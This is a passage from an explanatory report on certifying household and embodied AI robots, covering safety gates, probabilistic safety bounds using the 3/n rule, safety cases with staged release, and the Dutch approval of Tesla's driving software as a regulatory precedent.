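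The guarantee covers only what the gate can measure. Kim and colleagues note that a physical filter can't determine when handing someone a knife is dangerous. Stopping can also cause harm. Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, tilting the water by 22.3 degrees and spilling it. When the controller accounted for the liquid, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop and the tilt fell to 5.3 degrees. A robot carrying hot tea may therefore need to start braking earlier than one carrying a sponge, but a simple scanner can't detect what the robot is holding.

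The decision gate is supposed to handle such differences, but to do that it has to understand the situation. Sinha and colleagues observe that guardrails for a generalist robot may themselves have to be "safety generalists". The makers of such guardrails would then face the original problem again, because they would have to show that a second model with broad knowledge makes good decisions in situations nobody listed in advance.

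Early results suggest that the weak point is how robots interpret their surroundings. Tsai and colleagues describe 30 trials of a four-legged robot with a system that works out safe boundaries from camera images. The remaining failures occurred because the system misinterpreted the situation or put the boundary in the wrong place, not because it failed to enforce a correct boundary. Several safeguards can also fail together if they all rely on the same outdated information about the room.

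### Provable probabilistic safety

*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) proposes proving a limit on the probability of harm. It rejects the goal of proving a robot safe in every situation, because for large models in complex surroundings this takes too much computation and requires overly cautious assumptions. It also argues that ordinary simulation results are insufficient, because the simulator may differ from reality in ways that hide risk.

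One proposal is to limit the probability that a robot fails dangerously in a situation drawn at random from real use, which scenario tests of cars leave unknown. The maker would have to prove that this probability is below a threshold θ, the highest acceptable value, then repeatedly improve the robot and prove that it meets a lower threshold.

The proof has two parts. Engineers first identify a set of situations in which they can prove mathematically that the robot won't fail. For everything else, they draw situations at random in simulation and show that

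observed failure rate + sampling error + robot error + environment error < θ.

The sampling error arises because the simulation covers a limited number of situations. The robot error allows for differences between the simulated robot and the real one, and the environment error allows for differences between the simulated surroundings and the real ones.

He and colleagues mention a threshold of one failure per 10,000 items for robots that handle objects. Suppose a robot handles 300,000 items in simulation without failing. By the 3/n rule, the sampling error is about 1 in 100,000, which leaves 9 in 100,000 for the other two errors. If the maker can limit those only by comparing the simulation with physical trials, it needs about 33,000 physical trials that all match the simulation. The maker still needs real evidence, but the proof shows how much and where.

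This would give a regulator a number to compare with a published limit, and a maker couldn't hide a poor simulator behind millions of successful runs. Perlo and colleagues mention a similar rule as a strict option for policymakers, who could allow only robots that are "quantifiably proven safe".

The main obstacle is the environment error. To calculate it, the maker has to know how often each kind of situation occurs in real homes, but these frequencies change whenever owners think of a new request. He and colleagues suggest treating some human behaviour as a deliberate attempt, within reasonable limits, to defeat the safety measures. This avoids having to predict what people will do, but is likely to produce a much higher bound. They acknowledge that these errors remain difficult to measure and that nobody has yet developed a general framework for complex systems.

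Someone must also be able to recognise a failure, which is hard when the harm is delayed. Mathematics can't determine how much risk is acceptable. He and his colleagues take one threshold for driverless cars from a survey in which half the respondents would accept it, but they give none for injuries caused by household robots. For now, their proposal is a research programme, and an authority couldn't use it to approve a robot.

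### A safety case with staged release

A developer can combine physical limits, task tests and statistical bounds in a safety case, and state what none of them covers. Sinha and colleagues expect the case for a generalist robot to rely heavily on evaluation, mostly through question sets, simulation and limited physical trials, and they want evaluation to continue after release.

Tsai and colleagues propose that each claim name the outcome it protects, the evidence and assumptions behind it, who may change or bypass the protection, and how the robot can still recover. For a robot that carries hot drinks, the claim might be that it won't scald anyone. The evidence could be spill tests with different cups and floors, and the assumption could be that the robot recognises when a cup is full. The owner might be allowed to change the route but not the speed limit. If a new request arrives, the robot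 has to put the drink down safely before starting the new task. An assessor can check a claim like this without knowing every task the robot may perform.

The release would begin with a few robots under close supervision and expand as evidence accumulated. Singapore does this with autonomous shuttles, which keep safety operators on board until the vehicles comply with its national standard, TR 68. ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore give this as an example of phased safety and argue that a single certification isn't enough for systems that continue to learn.

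An authority can use the 3/n rule to help decide how quickly to expand the robots' use. If the robots have run for *n* hours without a serious injury and the authority allows another *n* hours, they would cause three serious injuries on average at the highest plausible rate. If it allows ten times as many hours, they would cause 30.

Suppose a maker starts with 125 robots working 8 hours a day, or 30,000 hours in the first month, and the authority lets the total hours double each month as long as nobody is seriously injured. The maker would pass 3 million hours in the eighth month, with 8,000 robots in use. If the model were dangerous, the maker would probably find out while the fleet was still small. But the calculation assumes that the new homes resemble the earlier ones. If the first customers are adults living alone, their hours are poor evidence about homes with toddlers, and the maker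 would have to start a new count for those homes.

Staged release makes the public part of the test, including visitors and children who didn't choose to take part. The people in the first homes face the greatest uncertainty. The method also works only if someone notices harm, connects it with the robot and reports it. An owner may not suspect the robot if a fire starts hours after it tidied the room.

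Most of the institutions needed for such a scheme do not exist. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) finds few comprehensive legal or safety frameworks specific to humanoids and service robots, and calls for certification procedures and standardised incident reports. Perlo and colleagues think it is unrealistic to expect existing consumer-safety laboratories, which test things like materials and locks, to evaluate these systems. They suggest that governments first decide which regulator is responsible.

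### The Dutch Tesla decision as a precedent

The Dutch approval of Tesla's driving software shows that a European authority will accept a large learned model based on audits, tests, driving data and monitoring, even if the model doesn't meet every fixed requirement. Gouweleeuw and Mostert add that each exemption from a requirement has its own monitoring requirements, and that the maker and the authority assess how software updates affect the exemptions. A robot regulator could copy most of this procedure, though this is an inference because their slides cover only vehicles.

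The standard of safety is much harder to carry over to general-purpose robots. Tesla's software has one task, driving, and a large body of rules and crash data describes how to do it safely. A household robot has no equivalent requirements for handing someone a knife or deciding which bottles to store in the same cupboard.

The approval also relies on a responsible driver. The nearest equivalent for a home robot would be an owner who watched it constantly and could stop it immediately, which would defeat the purpose of buying the robot.

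The decision also extended a familiar kind of assistance to more roads. RDW's *Explanation of European type approval Tesla with provisional validity in the Netherlands* notes that BMW and Ford already had approvals for hands-free driving on motorways. A robot maker could similarly win approval for moving boxes in one warehouse and then extend it to other sites. But going from folding towels to preparing a baby's food would be a new task with new dangers, even if the same model did both.

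Slovenia accepted another country's approval of Tesla's FSD without testing the system itself, as European rules allow, according to The Next Web's *Slovenia becomes the sixth EU country to clear Tesla’s FSD*. If household robots were approved in a similar way, one authority's mistake could affect homes across Europe.

The closest match to the Dutch case would be a humanoid that does one job in a workplace, beside a trained supervisor, where employers already record how often people doing that job get hurt. For a robot left alone with a small child, the decision provides a useful procedure but almost no guidance on how safe the robot would need to be.
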